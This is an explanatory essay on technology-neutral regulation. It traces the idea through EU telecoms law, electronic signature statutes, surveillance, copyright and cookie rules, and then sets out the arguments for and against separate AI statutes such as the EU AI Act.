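# Technology-neutral regulation and the case of AI law

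## What technology-neutral regulation means and why lawmakers adopted it

Technology-neutral regulation bases legal rules on an outcome, effect or function, without requiring or favouring a particular technology. Technology-specific regulation, its opposite, names a technology or technical property and attaches duties or rights to it. Governments adopted the neutral approach in the 1990s, first for electronic commerce and telecoms, and the European Union later made it a general aim of its law-making. They usually justify it by saying that technology changes faster than statutes do.

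A telecoms example shows how a technology-neutral rule differs from a technology-specific one. Suppose a former monopoly owns the lines into most homes, and a regulator wants it to let rivals use them. The rule could require access to the operator's "copper lines" or to "lines that carry up to 16 megabits per second." The first wording stops working when the operator replaces its copper with fibre, while the second lets the operator use either. The second wording is adapted from *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications* by Kamecke and Körber (2008), who thought the principle sound but most of its applications muddled. They explain that 16 megabits was in practice the top speed of ADSL2+, a way of sending broadband over copper. Even the neutral wording therefore contains a figure based on copper technology, which would need revising once customers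 expected faster speeds.

### From electronic commerce to telecoms

In July 1997 the Clinton administration proposed, in its policy framework for global electronic commerce, that rules for online trade should neither require nor assume a particular technology. European ministers meeting in Bonn the same month promised to try to write technology-neutral rules too. Lawmakers were then deciding, among other things, when a contract signed by computer should bind the parties, and nobody knew which signing method would become standard. By 2006 the idea was common enough in government policy that *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) opened with an overview of the policies that had adopted it.

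Telecoms law gave the phrase "technology-neutral regulation" a definition. European regulation had separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks, which made sense while each network carried its own service. Once everything was digital, several networks could carry the same service, and two firms could sell it under different rules. According to Kamecke and Körber, people feared that the old rules would recreate the barriers to entry that regulators were trying to remove.

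The European Commission reviewed the system in 1999 and settled on five principles. Regulation should have clearly defined policy objectives and do the minimum needed to meet them. It should improve legal certainty (how well people can predict what a rule requires of them) in a fast-moving market. It should aim to be technologically neutral, and regulators should enforce it as close as practicable to the regulated activity. Kamecke and Körber point out that neutrality can conflict with the other four principles, depending on the context.

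Legislators wrote the principle into the European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002), the "Framework Directive", which brought all transmission networks under a single regime. Recital 18, part of the explanatory preamble, defines neutral regulation as regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" any one kind of technology. The recital makes an exception for proportionate steps to promote specific services where justified, and gives digital television as an example because it uses radio spectrum more efficiently.

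The duty itself is in Article 8, since a recital only explains. The 2007 text of that article, *Policy objectives and regulatory principles*, requires national regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". The phrase is odd because "utmost account" is very strong and "desirability" is rather weak. A regulator that considered neutrality carefully and rejected it with reasons would seem to have complied. The directive lapsed in December 2020. Its replacement, a 2018 code, keeps a duty to apply the law in a technologically neutral way, but only so far as this is consistent with the code's other aims.

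### Neutrality in general law-making guidance

Outside telecoms, the principle appears mostly in advice to people who draft laws. The fullest version is in the European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023), a manual for the officials who prepare EU proposals. Tool #22, on research and innovation, advises them to aim for technology neutrality and avoid locking a law into one technical solution. It also includes a checklist with the yes-or-no question "Does the proposed legislation respect technology-neutrality?"

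The Commission also lists three drafting instruments. The main one is outcome-oriented legislation, which sets a measurable objective and lets those who must meet it choose the method. The Commission prefers this form in principle, unless there is a clear need to prescribe the method. It cites the EU regulation on personal protective equipment, such as helmets and gloves, whose technical requirements let makers choose any technology or material that does not harm the user's health or safety. The second instrument, the "test of alternatives", requires applicants for approval to justify their chosen solution against others. The third, the "top-runner approach", turns a better performance level into the requirement for everybody once someone has achieved it.

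Future-proofing means drafting a law so that it keeps working as technology changes, with few amendments. The Commission's checklist treats it separately from technology neutrality, although people often equate the two. For the question of whether a law's definitions are future-proof, the Commission suggests a different remedy, the sunset clause, which ends a law or part of it on a set date unless legislators renew it. A later question is whether it is clear which products and technologies a proposal covers, and wholly neutral language makes that hard to answer. The Commission admits the trade-off between certainty and flexibility and leaves officials to balance the two case by case.

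Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025, the reports in which the Commission weighs its options before it proposes a law. Only 40, or 18%, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, the subject of Tool #22. The Commission's review board had put the share at 35% for 2017 and 2018. Foresight, meaning structured thinking about possible futures, came up in 66 reports, but it shaped the baseline or the policy options in only 15–20% of the whole sample. These figures concern the tool as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about neutrality, but they suggest that a line in the toolbox often has little effect on a draft.

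Legislators gave a somewhat different reason for technology neutrality in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law. They explained in recital 15 that the protection of people would otherwise be easy to circumvent. If the law covered only certain techniques for handling personal data, a company could escape it by switching to another.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, backs the principle, as commentators sometimes note, but its *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) never uses the term "technology neutral". Ministers instead endorsed "agile, adaptive regulation" and "more outcome-focused regulatory approaches". The term appears in the Practical Guidance that a committee wrote to accompany the Recommendation, where almost the same sentence reads "agile, technology neutral and adaptive regulation".

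The Guidance also acknowledges drawbacks. The committee advises governments to keep prescriptive rules where they are necessary, "notably to provide legal certainty". It warns that firms may not know how to comply with an outcome-based rule, and recommends clear guidance and voluntary standards to help them. Some of the technical detail left out of the statute therefore ends up in documents that the legislature does not write.

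### Four things the phrase can mean

The texts above use "technology-neutral" in at least four senses, and a rule can satisfy one and fail another. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) complained that people assert that neutrality is the right approach to regulating information technology but use the concept in "divergent senses". He also asked whether neutrality was as desirable as everyone assumed, and whether it achieved what legislators wanted.

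The narrowest meaning is that the state does not impose a technology. Kamecke and Körber find this in the first half of recital 18 ("neither imposes") and call it the fundamental rule. Competition selects among technologies, and regulation may influence the result but should not settle it in advance. The EU followed this rule in its 1995 directive on television standards, which mandated no particular digital transmission system. European companies developed a family of systems through an industry group, and a standards body then adopted them.

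A law can favor some technologies even if it leaves all of them legal, so the second half of recital 18 bans discrimination. Kamecke and Körber stress that regulators may still treat technologies differently, and even distort competition between them, if a goal such as public security or the move to digital networks justifies it. Germany, for instance, exempted "technically new" public telephone services, such as calls over the internet, from providing emergency-call functions until the end of 2008, but did not exempt conventional telephony. On this reading, neutrality allows different rules for competing services as long as the regulator has a good reason for each difference.

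They add that the ban protects technologies, whereas most bans on discrimination protect people or companies. Technologies compete inside firms as well as between them. For example, an operator may have to choose between copper and fibre for its own network, and a rule that makes one option artificially cheap distorts that choice even if it harms no rival company.

In its third sense, neutrality means regulating effects. This is what the Commission has in mind with protective equipment, and what the OECD's members endorsed. A rule about effects can still discriminate between technologies. If lawmakers raised the speed in the access rule from 16 megabits to one that copper cannot carry, the text would still name no technology, but only fibre would comply. Kamecke and Körber conclude that nobody can tell whether a regulation is neutral without an economic analysis of what it does.

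In the last sense, neutrality is a drafting technique in which legislators word a law generally enough that it will still apply when products change. Koops thinks this is the most useful reading, but he argues that legislators should abstract away from concrete technologies only as far as the law both lasts and provides enough legal certainty. His criteria for striking that balance bear on how much detail a rule needs.

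Much of the disagreement over whether a law is technology-neutral arises because people use the term in different senses. The EU's AI Act names a technology in its title, but its drafters could still be correct in describing its definition of AI as technology-neutral, because they meant that it was neutral among kinds of AI.

### Longevity and room for innovation

One of the two main reasons lawmakers have given for technology-neutral regulation is that a neutral law should last longer. The underlying problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is new, lawmakers can still steer it easily, but they cannot yet see what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, people and businesses have built around it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

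Neutral drafting only partly solves the dilemma. A law about effects does not require lawmakers to guess which technology will succeed, but they still need to know which effects to name, and part of the dilemma is that they lack this knowledge early on. This is not a serious problem when people use a new technology to cause a familiar harm, as with fraud by email. But if the technology brings a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, a neutral statute may miss it just as a specific one would.

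The other reason is to leave room for innovation. The Commission argues in the Toolbox that the more detail a law prescribes, the less room it leaves for solutions not yet invented, even ones that would serve the law's purpose better. Prescriptive rules also tend to suit established firms, because drafters write them with those firms' products in mind.

The two reasons often support the same rule, as with the protective-equipment regulation, which lets manufacturers bring in new materials without legislators having to amend it. They diverged in a 2007 change to the EU's telecoms rules. The Commission keeps a list of markets in which it thinks national regulators should consider imposing duties without waiting for a firm to abuse its position. One entry had covered access to "metallic" loops, the copper wires between the exchange and the customer. The Commission deleted "metallic", and the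 entry then covered fibre as well.

Removing "metallic" made the entry more durable, since it would still apply after copper was replaced, but Kamecke and Körber thought the change was a mistake. They argued that the word referred to a particular bottleneck, the old network that the former monopolies had supposedly inherited, and was not a preference for copper. That inheritance was the historical justification for regulation. Without the word, the same duties could apply to new networks that nobody had inherited. Since national regulators usually follow the Commission's list, a broader entry tends to mean more regulation in practice. Kamecke and Körber described neutrality used in this way as a possible "Trojan Horse" that brings rules into new markets without anyone first showing a need for them.

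They would have accepted the wider wording provided customers treated the non-metallic services as real substitutes for the metallic ones and the wider market passed the Commission's usual test for regulating in advance. That test requires high and lasting barriers to entry, no tendency towards effective competition, and a problem that ordinary competition law cannot fix.

The circumvention argument from data protection is a reasonable reply. If the duty covers only copper, the incumbent can escape it by upgrading to fibre, and rivals lose access just as the better network arrives. A copper-only duty also burdens one technology and spares the other, which looks like discrimination in the sense of recital 18. Neutral wording cannot settle which side is right, because that depends on whether, in the market, the owner of the new fibre holds the same kind of bottleneck as the owner of the old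 copper.

A law can also make room for innovation without neutral or lasting text. EU rules on approving motor vehicles set detailed requirements, but an exemption clause lets a national authority, with the European Commission's authorisation, approve a new technology that does not meet some of them. Lawmakers give up longevity altogether when they use sunset clauses, which set a date for a law to expire. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), its plan for reforming how the EU makes law, the Commission promises to use such clauses "where appropriate", under the heading "Future-proof and adaptive regulation".

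## Choosing how much technical detail to put in a rule: electronic signatures and telecoms

Drafters of a law about technology have to decide how much technical detail to include. It helps to decide in four steps: state the aim; choose whether the rule refers to an outcome, a function or a named technology; decide who supplies the detail the text leaves out; and set a date for review. Electronic signatures make a good test case because lawmakers tackled the same problem in very different ways between 1995 and 2000, and we can now see how their laws fared.

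Suppose a carpenter orders $20,000 worth of oak online from a timber merchant and later denies placing the order. The law requires a signature for the sale, as it does in most US states for goods worth $500 or more. The carpenter may have typed a name at the end of an email, clicked "I agree" on the merchant's website, or attached a digital signature. In this field, "digital signature" means only the kind of electronic signature made with public-key cryptography.

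### The four drafting decisions

The aim of electronic signature law is to let people make binding contracts by computer, without making it too easy to forge a signature or disown one. Drafters can go wrong by writing a technology into the aim itself. Utah's Digital Signature Act, passed in 1995 and largely rewritten in 1996, had four stated purposes. Three concerned reliable messages, fraud and uniform rules between states. The other, as Biddle (1996) explained in *Misplaced Priorities*, was to implement technical standards such as X.509, a format for the certificates that identify signers. The Act could therefore fall short of one of its aims just because people preferred another way of signing.

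The drafter next chooses the kind of rule. An outcome rule might require businesses to be able to prove who agreed to what. A functional rule would accept any method that identifies the signer and shows approval. A technology-specific rule would require public-key cryptography. Koops advises the drafter to consider the goal of the regulation, the nature and turbulence of the technology, how urgently people need legal certainty, and how much room there is to interpret the text.

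For signatures in the mid-1990s, these criteria conflicted. The goal did not depend on any particular method, and nobody knew which method would become standard, so both favoured abstract wording. But merchants wanted to know at once whether an emailed order would bind the buyer, which favoured a concrete rule. Judges can usually read "signature" broadly in contract cases but have less freedom to stretch a word in criminal cases.

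Koops suggests three ways to handle the conflict. In multi-level legislation, the statute states the principle, and the technical detail goes in lower-level rules, which officials can change faster. Open-ended wording lets judges and regulators fit the text to new cases. A mixed approach combines abstract and concrete rules, with periodic evaluation, so that users of current technology know what is required of them and the law can still accommodate newer methods.

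These remedies mostly work by letting somebody other than the legislature fill in the law. Almada (2024), in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, goes further and argues that technology-neutral regulation is simply the delegation of that power. If so, who fills in a statute and what legal limits bind them matter more than whether the statute mentions a technology. For the carpenter's order, a ministry could fill in the law by issuing technical regulations, a judge could do it, or the two parties could agree beforehand how they will sign.

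### Utah's technology-specific law

To create a digital signature, the carpenter's software reduces the order to a short code, called a digest, and encrypts the digest with a private key that only the carpenter should hold. The merchant decrypts it with the matching public key, which anyone may have, and compares the result with a new digest of the order. If the two match, somebody with the private key signed exactly this text.

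The match does not prove that the carpenter signed, since an impostor could publish a key under the carpenter's name. A third party, called a certification authority, therefore checks the carpenter's identity and issues a certificate that links the carpenter to the key.

Utah built its statute around this arrangement. It offered licences to certification authorities, required annual audits and made most licensees post a financial guaranty. A digital signature backed by a licensed authority counted as valid and carried legal presumptions that put a merchant who held one in a strong position. The Act did much less for a merchant with only a typed name or a click. Its drafters noted in their commentary that other law could still decide what counted as a signature, so the legal status of those two methods stayed roughly the same.

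Because Utah regulated one technology closely, it also had to decide who would pay when something went wrong in an industry that barely existed. Biddle thought it decided badly, because someone who was careless with their private key faced potentially unlimited losses, far more than credit-card holders risked, while the guaranty in effect capped what a certification authority would pay. More than ten states were by then developing digital-signature laws, and Biddle warned them against copying Utah's allocation of liability.

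The scheme's backers expected a lively market. One of them, quoted by Government Technology, predicted that national banks would certify high-risk keys for high fees and that corner businesses would handle the small ones. Meanwhile, the legislature kept adjusting the scheme. The 1995 text reserved licences for lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and certain public bodies, and let the state approve cryptographic systems. The legislature removed both provisions a year later. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) then changed "shall" to "may" in the clause that had obliged a state agency to act as a certification authority.

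Utah repealed the Act with effect from 1 May 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, a summary of the repeal, gives two reasons: the Act was at odds with newer, technology-neutral state and federal laws, and public-key technology had not been widely adopted in the state. It also describes the technology as widely considered one of the safest available. Utah had picked a sound method that few people wanted to use, and a drafter can make that mistake even with excellent technical advice.

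The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed the scheme by striking out 29 sections and amending 12 others, including passages on limited liability companies and on licences to handle controlled substances. References to the scheme had spread through the state's code, so undoing one technical choice meant editing laws that had little to do with signatures.

### Neutral laws and functional equivalence

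UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, took the opposite course in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national laws. It relied on functional equivalence, treating a new method as legally equal to an old one if it serves the same function. In the guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (1999) lists the functions of paper: everyone can read it, it stays unaltered, each party can keep a copy, a signature can authenticate it, and courts accept it. The drafters asked how an electronic message could serve each function, and warned against demanding more security from it than from paper.

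Article 7 applies this approach to signatures. It requires a method that identifies the signer, indicates the signer's approval, and is "as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose" in all the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties.

The carpenter's typed name would probably pass this test if the two had traded by email for years, but that is more doubtful for a $20,000 first order from a stranger. A click on "I agree" clearly shows approval, but something else, such as a password-protected account, has to identify the carpenter. The digital signature should pass easily, though it gets no special status for being cryptographic.

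A judge or arbitrator normally applies the test, and only after a dispute has begun. UNCITRAL's *Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007) lists 13 factors that may count, including the size of the transaction, how often the parties trade, the customs of the industry, insurance against unauthorised messages and the cost of other methods. With so many factors to weigh, a merchant deciding today whether to ship the oak will not get a firm answer.

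The reliability test also had a loophole. A carpenter who had sent the order could try to get out of it by arguing that a typed name was not reliable enough for such a sum. The UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications closed this loophole. Under the convention, a method also counts if it is proven in fact to have identified the signer and shown the signer's intention. UNCITRAL describes the convention as amending parts of the Model Law in light of commercial practice.

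American legislators left reliability out of the definition. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic signature as a "sound, symbol, or process" attached to or associated with a record that a person adopts with the intent to sign. A typed name and a click both qualify if the carpenter meant to sign. But intent can be hard to prove. US courts had already split over whether the letterhead on a fax was a signature, depending on whether they found that the sender intended it as one.

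The merchant must also show that the carpenter sent the order. Most states address this through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute based on UNCITRAL's text. It allows proof "in any manner", and its official comments give a name typed in an emailed purchase order as an example of a signature that can be attributed to the sender. The neutral American laws therefore established that a typed name or a click can be valid, but left parties to prove who typed or clicked with ordinary evidence.

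Congress limited the states' power to depart from this neutrality. Under the E-SIGN Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), states may substitute their own procedures only if these do not require a specific technology or "accord greater legal status or effect" to one. Utah's Act gave one technology greater status, yet the state adopted the neutral uniform act in 2000, and both laws were in force for six years.

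The neutral texts have lasted well. By January 2007 at least 23 countries had passed laws based on the Model Law. UNCITRAL wrote that "very few" had given up its neutrality, but the footnote lists seven such countries, including India and South Africa. Some legislatures evidently wanted more certainty than article 7 offered. The E-SIGN Act is still in force, and UNCITRAL (2026) was preparing to consolidate the 1996 Model Law with its later texts.

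Functional equivalence depends on listing the right functions, and people can disagree about what they are. In 2023 Utah defined "digital signature" again, as a tamper-evident electronic seal "equivalent in function and status to a notary seal". The National Notary Association objected in *UT House Bill 470* that the bill confused a notary's services with a technological solution. A seal can show that nobody has altered a document, but a notary also checks who is signing it.

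### Europe's two tiers

In Directive 1999/93/EC, the EU tried to combine the approaches. Its lower tier covered any electronic data attached to other data and used to authenticate it. Courts could not reject such a signature solely because it was electronic or lacked an approved certificate. The upper tier was for "advanced" signatures, which had to be uniquely linked to the signer, able to identify the signer, created by means under the signer's sole control, and linked to the text so that any later change would show. An advanced signature that also had a "qualified" certificate and came from a secure device had the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

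A carpenter's typed name or click therefore fell into the lower tier. The merchant could offer it as evidence, but a court might still find it unconvincing. A public-key signature could reach the upper tier if the carpenter had paid for the right certificate and hardware. UNCITRAL saw the attraction of such laws, which let the parties make a commercial decision about whether the extra certainty is worth the cost and inconvenience.

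The four conditions for an advanced signature name no technology, but together they describe public-key cryptography fairly closely. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that laws that name no technology are often written with one in mind, and that this becomes apparent when a newer technology arrives. The requirement of "sole control" fits a smart card in the signer's pocket, but it fits less well when a service provider keeps the key on a server and the signer unlocks it by phone. *How To Make Bad Law*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, uses the directive's upper tier as an example of legislators writing detailed technical provisions for the uncertainties of the day instead of specifying the result they wanted.

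The directive required the Commission to review it by July 2003, but the Commission did not report until March 2006, the month Utah's repeal became law. It found that the directive had secured legal recognition for electronic signatures in general, but that people used qualified signatures much less than expected. Service providers had little reason to build a signature that customers could use everywhere, and banks preferred systems for their own services. The Commission proposed no immediate revision.

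The EU replaced the directive with the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, whose signature rules took effect in July 2016. The regulation kept the two tiers and the privilege for qualified signatures. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, which removed differences between national versions of the directive. It also loosened the wording on control. Signers must be able to use the key under their sole control "with a high level of confidence", which allows keys to be kept on a remote server.

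European legislators predicted demand about as poorly as Utah's did, but their mistake did less damage because the lower tier expressly protected every other method. A merchant relying on a typed name therefore had some statutory support while demand for qualified signatures was low. A legislature that wants to promote a particular technology is safer putting it in an optional upper tier, as long as the basic rule works without it.

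### When judges supply the detail

Legislators can also choose to leave old wording alone, and judges then have to decide whether it covers something new. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the case of a dentist in The Hague who had tampered with his meter to take electricity from the grid. The criminal code punished the taking of "goods", which people understood as physical objects. As Leenes (2019) recounts in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, the court reasoned that the provision was meant to protect an owner's assets. It held that the dentist had committed theft, because electricity had value and people could control, transfer and accumulate it.

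The court applied the same reasoning in 1982, when it held that money in a bank account was a "good". The reasoning was harder to apply to computer data. In 1983 a lower court treated copied source code as stolen goods, but in the mid-1990s the Supreme Court held that data were not goods. A robbery victim who reveals a PIN still knows it, and the owner of copied files still has them, so neither has lost control of the information. In 2012 the court held that a mask and an amulet in the online game RuneScape could be stolen, because only one player could have them at a time.

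One word thus covered electricity, bank credit and a virtual amulet, but not copied files. It remained useful for more than ninety years, as advocates of open wording hope such terms will, but it created uncertainty for defendants. Some scholars objected in 1921 that the court had punished an act the code did not clearly forbid. The Dutch legislature eventually amended the code to deal with data that has monetary value. A judge's creative reading of "signature" in contract law is easier to accept because it doesn't send anyone to prison.

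### Neutral words with unequal effects

In telecoms, neutral wording caused trouble more through its effects than its meaning. For instance, deleting "metallic" from the EU's definition of the local-loop market exposed fibre to duties designed for copper. The 16-megabit access rule, by contrast, leaves firms free to use either. Kamecke and Körber point out that copper and fibre carry different signals with different technical and economic properties, so using a single word for both may put unlike services into one market.

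They also describe an "access paradox". To let rivals into a network, a regulator has to specify a point where they can connect, and the location of that point depends on the technology. Opening it changes what everyone has an incentive to build. Rewording the rule can't remove this effect, so the regulator has to justify it by the competition that access creates.

In 2005 Deutsche Telekom began installing VDSL, a faster broadband technology, in selected German cities. The German government wanted to exempt new markets from regulation temporarily so that early profits would reward the investment. Opponents replied that older ADSL lines could deliver most of the same services, so neutrality required the same access duties for VDSL. The Commission agreed and made the German regulator extend its market definition.

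Kamecke and Körber thought this reasoning was self-defeating. If VDSL offered the same service as ADSL, the regulated price of ADSL already limited the price of VDSL, because no customer would pay more for a perfect substitute. If the service was different, it was an innovation that regulators were supposed to treat cautiously under EU law. They added that guaranteed access would discourage rivals from building their own networks, and so could make VDSL the standard by default.

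The Commission answered that rivals confined to ADSL might be unable to compete with Deutsche Telekom at all. Its argument is the stronger one once customers want speeds that ADSL cannot reach, because the old product then no longer restrains the price of the new one. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany's special provision for new markets, without settling the economic argument. It ruled this way mainly because the provision limited the discretion that EU law gave the national regulator.

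Radio spectrum is a less contentious example. Since 2009 EU law has required most spectrum licences to be technology-neutral, so an operator with an old 2G licence can switch to 4G with the regulator's permission. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, note that engineers still have to divide the spectrum into blocks, with gaps between them to prevent interference, and that they do this with particular technologies in mind. For example, a channel with a return path suits two-way communication better than broadcasting, even if the licence allows both.

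### Performance standards and small firms

Engineers and economists describe the same choice as one between performance standards, which state the required result, and design standards, which prescribe how to achieve it. Maxwell and Bourreau generally prefer performance standards, for much the same reasons as the Commission.

Small firms may nevertheless find a design standard easier to comply with. If the rule requires a certain component, a company without lawyers or engineers can comply by buying and installing it. The timber merchant cannot do this under article 7, which requires an appropriately reliable method without specifying one. Maxwell and Bourreau base this argument on principle and older work on standards and do not estimate the cost, so a drafter would still need to ask the firms concerned.

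Their remedy is to list examples of technologies that satisfy the standard while still allowing others. Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act of 1998 did something similar. It described a "secure" electronic signature by its functions, then provided that a digital signature with a trustworthy certificate would qualify automatically. A cautious merchant could use such a signature, and an inventor could still try to meet the functional test with another technology.

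Such a list of examples has to be kept up to date, and firms may come to treat it as the only safe option, which would bring back the bias towards particular technologies that the neutral rule was meant to avoid. The examples are easier to change if they are in guidance or technical standards, but firms then depend on those documents being published on time, as makers of AI systems in Europe have found.

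Performance standards burden regulators too. An inspector can see whether a required component is present, but checking a result may require tests, data and expert judgement. Maxwell and Bourreau accept that a performance standard may be the wrong choice where compliance is hard to verify and failure would be very dangerous, as with safety at nuclear power plants.

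## Deciding whether a technology needs its own law

When a general rule fits a technology badly, legislators can write a separate law for that technology. Well before the debate over AI statutes, scholars defended such laws in surveillance, copyright and data protection, for a different reason in each field.

### Expiry as a safeguard in surveillance law

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argued in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that a statute's going out of date, usually seen as a defect, can be a safeguard. If a statute lets the police monitor one named technology, the power loses its value once people switch to another. The police then have to ask legislators to grant a new power. Under a neutral statute, the existing power covers the new technology without a vote, even if that technology reveals far more about people's lives.

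When a law written for one technology becomes outdated, legislators can reconsider it, but they may have to do so at a bad time for careful review. In 1986, the US Congress wrote its law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled from a phone, in terms of telephone lines. It had to revisit the law once people moved online, and in October 2001 it extended the power to internet traffic. It did this through the USA PATRIOT Act, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1, six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

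Orin Kerr, another scholar of surveillance law, values neutrality in this field. He defends the "third-party doctrine", under which the US Constitution generally does not protect information people have given to someone else, such as a bank. According to a critic at the Cato Institute, Kerr's first reason is that the doctrine is technologically neutral, so criminals cannot use new technology to upset the balance between security and privacy. If police powers covered only telephones, suspects could switch to a messaging app.

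Ohm's argument is strongest for laws that give power to the state, because citizens are freer once the power lapses. It is much weaker for laws that protect people from companies, because if those lapse, the public loses its protection while the legislature decides what to do. A sunset clause would also force legislators to reconsider a law, on a date they choose, and it can be used in a technology-neutral statute.

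### Copyright and unforeseen technologies

The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, objected that Congress was applying copyright to inventions whose harms and benefits it could not weigh. A new technology may look like an old one but harm copyright owners less and benefit the public more. Film studios, for example, fought the home video recorder and later earned a significant part of their income from pre-recorded cassettes.

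Greenberg also thought that neutral words leave too much to a judge's point of view. Aereo, an American company, streamed broadcast television using a separate tiny antenna for each subscriber, hoping to avoid "publicly performing" the programmes, which requires the owner's permission. In 2014 a majority of the Supreme Court looked at what customers received, found it much like cable television, and ruled against Aereo. Justice Scalia, dissenting, looked at how the equipment worked and concluded that the subscribers were making the transmissions.

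Greenberg proposed that Congress list categories of technology, such as devices for recording audiovisual works, and give copyright owners rights over those and their equivalents. An expert agency would decide whether an invention was equivalent to something on the list. If it was not, the inventor would usually pay a fee set by the agency, and the copyright owner could not shut the invention down.

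Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, accepted most of Greenberg's criticism of technology-neutral law but doubted that technology-specific law would solve the problems. Greenberg had argued that "no skateboards in the park" is clearer than "no vehicles in the park". Linford asked whether a Segway is a skateboard. Every item on a list of technologies has unclear boundaries, and a judge who compares an invention with a video recorder must still decide whether to compare how they work or what they produce. Linford also pointed to the technology-specific provisions that Congress had already added to copyright law, often at an industry's request. They are hard to understand and so narrow that they give almost no guidance on later inventions.

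Linford's account of Congress also poses a problem for Ohm, because lawmakers may not update a statute when it becomes outdated. In the early 1980s members introduced bills to legalise home video recording, but Congress then waited for the Supreme Court to rule. Linford preferred to keep the neutral act and have courts consider awarding an ongoing royalty where they would otherwise ban a useful technology.

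Canadian judges have tried to adjust a neutral copyright statute themselves, with mixed results. In a case about song previews in online music shops, described in Craig (2016), *Technological Neutrality*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to judge the shops' use of the music by the total number of previews streamed, because that would have put digital services at a disadvantage. In 2015 the same court held that, under the statute, the digital copies a broadcaster makes while preparing a programme were copies like any other. Craig finds both approaches too narrow and wants courts to ask how applying the law to a new technology would serve the purposes of copyright. A company planning a new service would still struggle to predict which approach a court will take.

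Linford has the stronger argument on drafting, because Greenberg's list would increase the number of disputes it was meant to end. But Greenberg is still right that legislators who write "later developed" accept consequences they cannot estimate.

### Cookies and specific rules with a neutral aim

Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, argue that a law sometimes has to be technology-specific to be neutral. They distinguish three objectives that people tend to conflate. The innovation objective is to avoid rules that favour one design and so stifle others, and the sustainability objective is to keep the law from becoming outdated too soon. The compensation objective is to adopt a technology-specific rule whenever a particular design threatens the substance of a human right.

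The EU's "cookie directive" of 2009 regulates one technical operation in order to give people online roughly the privacy they already had offline. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device and reads on the next visit. Before cookies, a person could browse a shop's catalogue without the shop recognising them the following week. The directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads what is already there, unless the service strictly needs it.

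This argument is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what the earlier level of protection was and whether the technology really lowered it. A specific rule can also become a formality, as with the consent banners that people routinely click away. Still, drafters can use the argument as a test. They can name a technology when it has weakened a right that the general law was supposed to secure, and they should be able to explain how it did so.

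### Relying on general law for AI

In 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the American technology-policy institute ITIF, argued that the EU's draft AI Act was not technology-neutral because it would regulate many AI systems that posed no new problem. The Center held that if an automated process is acceptable without AI, it should not face extra duties because it uses AI. It accepted special rules for risks that only AI creates, and thought "uninterpretable" machine learning, whose workings people cannot follow, might warrant such rules.

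This argument amounts to a call for a more specific law. A statute limited to uninterpretable machine learning would treat some kinds of AI differently from others, and a company could escape it by switching to a different kind. The AI Act also puts its heavier duties mainly on certain uses, so a broad definition of AI burdens fewer products than the Center implied. But the Center's underlying question is a good one. If a simple spreadsheet formula and a neural network reject the same job applicants, a law that requires only the neural network's maker to test for bias needs a justification.

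Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, takes a similar view from a different political starting point. In an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, he asked why AI should be treated differently from other products and urged policymakers to focus on incentives and accountability. He made an exception for truly autonomous AI agents, whose emergence he called a concern.

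The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout worries that special laws for AI will weaken ordinary ones. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she notes that AI companies have asked for their own regulator, immunity from the antitrust rules against collusion, and federal law that overrides state law. She has in mind the precedent of Section 230, the 1990s American statute that shielded internet platforms from much ordinary liability. She argues that lawsuits prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because investors avoid products that could bring ruinous claims. Companies also find it easier to capture one new regulator than dozens of state attorneys general and thousands of private litigants.

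Teachout does not oppose new safety laws that add to existing ones, only those that replace them. Drafters can partly meet her objection by stating that existing claims and penalties survive, but they also need to check the rest of the statute for provisions that limit other laws. The AI Act leaves much other law in place, but it also harmonises rules across the EU, so member states cannot add their own restrictions on AI within its scope unless the Act allows them to.

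Some governments rely mainly on existing law. In a 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles in their own fields and proposed no general AI statute. Australia consulted in 2024 on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 kept existing laws as the foundation. This approach allows narrow exceptions. For example, Britain now requires platforms to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours.

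### Arguments for a separate AI statute

Supporters of AI statutes often begin by contrasting AI with telecoms, where regulators mainly wanted fair competition between networks. AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, so harm to people matters more than fairness between technologies. The risks also depend partly on the technology. Large models can develop abilities their makers did not plan, which makes "intended purpose" an unreliable basis for a rule. A model trained on past decisions can also repeat past discrimination on a large scale.

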